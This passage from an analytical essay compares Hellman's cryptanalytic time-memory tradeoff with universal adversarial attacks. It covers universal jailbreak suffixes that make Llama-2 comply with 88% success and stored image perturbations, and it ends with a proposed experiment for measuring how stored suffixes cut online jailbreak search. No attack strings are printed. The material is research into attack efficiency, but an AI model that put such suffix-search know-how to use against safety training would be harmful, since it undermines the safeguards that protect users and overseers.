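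### Where the comparison breaks down

The table compares Hellman's method with the best of the 50 suffixes that Huang and colleagues made for Llama-2. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix holds about 300 bits.

| | Hellman's tables for 2⁵⁶ keys | Best of 50 suffixes on Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data | 2.4 terabytes | 300 bits |
| Offline cost | 2⁵⁶ evaluations | 12.8 million (2^23.6) candidate suffixes and 2,500 replies |
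| Online cost per target | Up to 2^37.3 evaluations, plus false alarms | 1 query |
| Success rate | About 55%, or 80% with twice as many tables | 88%, or 80% on new requests |
| How the attacker checks for success | Decrypts the block with the key | Judges the reply, possibly wrongly |

**Success and budget.** A codebreaker can also give up some success by building only a share p of the tables. This multiplies the memory M, the online time T and the success rate by about p, so TM² = p³N². Building more tables restores the success rate. But once an attacker has found the best single universal suffix of a given length, more offline work can't raise its success rate. To succeed more often, the attacker has to store more suffixes, adapt the suffix online or allow a longer one. The attack budget has no counterpart in Hellman's method, where a key is either right or wrong.

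Hellman's tables find only keys that the offline computation passed through, so that computation has to be about as large as the whole key space. Universal attacks also work on inputs the attacker never saw. A few hundred pictures were enough to make one against GoogLeNet in 2016, and the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) gives a fooling rate of about 50% for 2,000 pictures.

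Hellman's tables save memory because the codebreaker can regenerate a chain of hundreds of thousands of keys from each stored pair. A universal attack is instead applied as stored, and it works on different inputs because they share a weakness. For images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute this weakness to correlations between different parts of the decision boundary. The Llama-2 suffix takes up 300 bits and works on most requests, while the same 300 bits would hold only two of Hellman's chains, which together contain about one in every 87 billion possible keys.

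The list of common outputs that Fiat and Naor store, rather than the chains, is the part of cryptanalysis that most resembles a universal attack. Naor and Sieradzki give the example of a function f that sends half of its inputs to a single value w. A codebreaker who stores only w and one input that produces it can solve half of all challenges without evaluating f. As with a universal suffix, a tiny amount of advice works on many targets because the function is far from random.

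Other kinds of structure can help codebreakers. Hellman pointed out that if f ran through all N keys in one cycle, endpoints spaced √N apart would cover every key with T = M = √N. But structure is usually hard to exploit with chains, because applying a function many times seems to destroy it. Dinur and Golovnev report the first case in which exploiting a particular problem's structure improved on Fiat and Naor's general method. The problem is to prepare a list of n numbers so that, given any total, one can quickly find two of them that add up to it. Dinur and Golovnev broke the function into about n smaller ones before applying the general method.

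Hellman's tables are sorted, so checking a value against a whole table takes about one step. An attacker with a list of suffixes has no such index and must try them one after another. The attacker can fix the order before seeing any reply, so the attack is non-adaptive. Hellman's online search is adaptive because each evaluation starts from the result of the previous one. According to Chawin and colleagues, the only known non-adaptive ways to invert a random function f are the trivial ones, which store nearly everything or evaluate f nearly everywhere. A short list of suffixes would probably be just as useless if many requests did not share weaknesses.

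**Lower bounds.** Researchers have proved no bound like Yao's for learned models. The basic inequality sets no minimum on storage or computation, and no such minimum could hold for every model, since a classifier might have one perturbation that works on every picture. Yao's bound is also limited, applying to random functions but not to every function. If f(K) = K, for example, finding the key takes no work. Random functions have an exact mathematical description, and a bound for learned models would need a similarly exact description of the models that training produces.

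### Testing for a power law

Hellman's relation is a power law in which online time is inversely proportional to the square of memory, so a plot of time against memory on logarithmic axes is a straight line with a slope of −2. Ten times the memory cuts the time by a factor of 100, however much memory the attacker already has. If universal attacks followed a similar law, each tenfold increase in the number of stored perturbations or suffixes would improve the attack by the same factor. If the curve levelled off instead, storing more would eventually stop helping.

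Telling these apart requires measurements over a wide range of input counts. In worked example (b), where every pair of normals has a cosine of 0.01, the size of a universal perturbation eventually levels off at ten times the input-specific size. But between 1 and 10 inputs, its slope on a log-log plot is 0.48, almost the same as the 0.5 of a true square-root law. Between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs, the slope is only 0.02.

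*Cocktail Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2024) has the most useful data on stored sets. Li, Liao and colleagues trained K universal perturbations together with a small network that picks one of them for each new picture. The next table shows results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using one of their four training methods. The slope describes how quickly the attack's failure rate, the share of pictures it does not fool, falls as K grows from one to five. A slope of −1 would mean that five times as many perturbations leave a fifth as many failures.

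| l-infinity budget | One perturbation | Five perturbations | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.6% | 29.0% | −0.06 |
| 6 | 72.7% | 87.0% | −0.46 |
| 10 | 94.6% | 99.0% | −1.05 |

The slope depends heavily on the budget, whereas Hellman's is −2 for any number of keys. Li and colleagues also tried three, seven and nine perturbations at a budget of 6 and report no significant improvement beyond five. This is weak evidence that the curve levels off. If the slope of −0.46 continued, nine perturbations would succeed on about 90% of pictures, only three percentage points more than five do. Li and colleagues give these results only as charts, where a rise that small could easily look like a plateau.

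These measurements also concern a different tradeoff from Hellman's, in which extra memory shortens the online time. Storing five perturbations instead of one raised the fooling rate, but it also increased the time needed to pick a perturbation from less than 0.1 milliseconds per picture to about 2.4. The tradeoff was still a good one, since the five perturbations fooled more pictures than two generators, which had fooling rates of about 84% and took 10 milliseconds per picture. Training time grew with the size of the set, from 56 minutes for one perturbation to 414 for nine.

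Li and colleagues' results also show why adding stored attacks works less well than adding tables. Hellman gets a nearly independent table just by shortening the encrypted block differently. When Li and colleagues ran the same search three times, on average 92% of the pictures fooled by either perturbation in a pair were fooled by both. Five perturbations from separate runs raised the fooling rate only from 72.7% to 76.6%. Training the perturbations together reduced the overlap to 71% in the test with three, and this reduction made the larger gain shown in the table possible.

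Data on dictionaries show a similar concentration. *LSDAT* (2021) attacks classifiers that reveal only their final label, and it can take its starting images from a stored dictionary. In one test with 384 successful attacks, a single stored image accounted for 46.8% of the successes and the best five for 86.7%. Additional images contribute less and less, but these figures are shares of the successful attacks, so they reach 100% at the end of the dictionary whatever the overall success rate is, and can't show whether that rate levels off. The published results for lists of suffixes can't show this either, because they cover only the best single suffix and the full list of 50.

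A stored starting point saves online time, as Hellman's tables do, but the saving looks more like a head start of about one step than a power law. In Guesmi and colleagues' test on ImageNet, PGD from an unaltered picture succeeded 25% of the time after one step, 66% after three and 84% after five. From the stored pattern, it succeeded 44% of the time after one step and 79% after three. By interpolation, PGD without the pattern would need about 2.0 steps to reach 44% and 4.4 to reach 79%, so the pattern saved about 1 step and 1.4 steps respectively. Guesmi and colleagues didn't vary the number of stored patterns per pair of classes, so their data can't be used to plot time against memory.

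The clearest power law for adversarial attacks is the earlier rule that an attack using k random directions out of d needs a budget proportional to √(d/k), which gives a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot against k. Random directions take no offline search, and a computer can regenerate them from a short seed, so this rule doesn't describe a tradeoff between stored data and time.

The available data thus suggest that the curve levels off, at least for small sets of image perturbations, but they are not conclusive. None of these experiments measures online computation at a fixed success rate and budget while the amount of stored data grows. Image attacks would also be poorly suited to measuring this. PGD already succeeds on every image within 20 steps in Guesmi and colleagues' ImageNet tests, so stored data could reduce the number of steps by at most a factor of 20.

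Suffixes leave more room, since a single GCG search scores 256,000 candidates. A tester could fix the model, the suffix length and a success rate, then store 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 suffixes chosen to complement each other. For each storage size, the tester would count how many candidates an online search needs, including the stored ones it tries. With Hellman's slope of −2, each tenfold increase in storage would cut the count by a factor of 100, so even a count of 256,000 would reach a single attempt in fewer than three increases. A shallower power law could continue for longer. If the curve levelled off, the count would stop falling while the search still needed many candidates.
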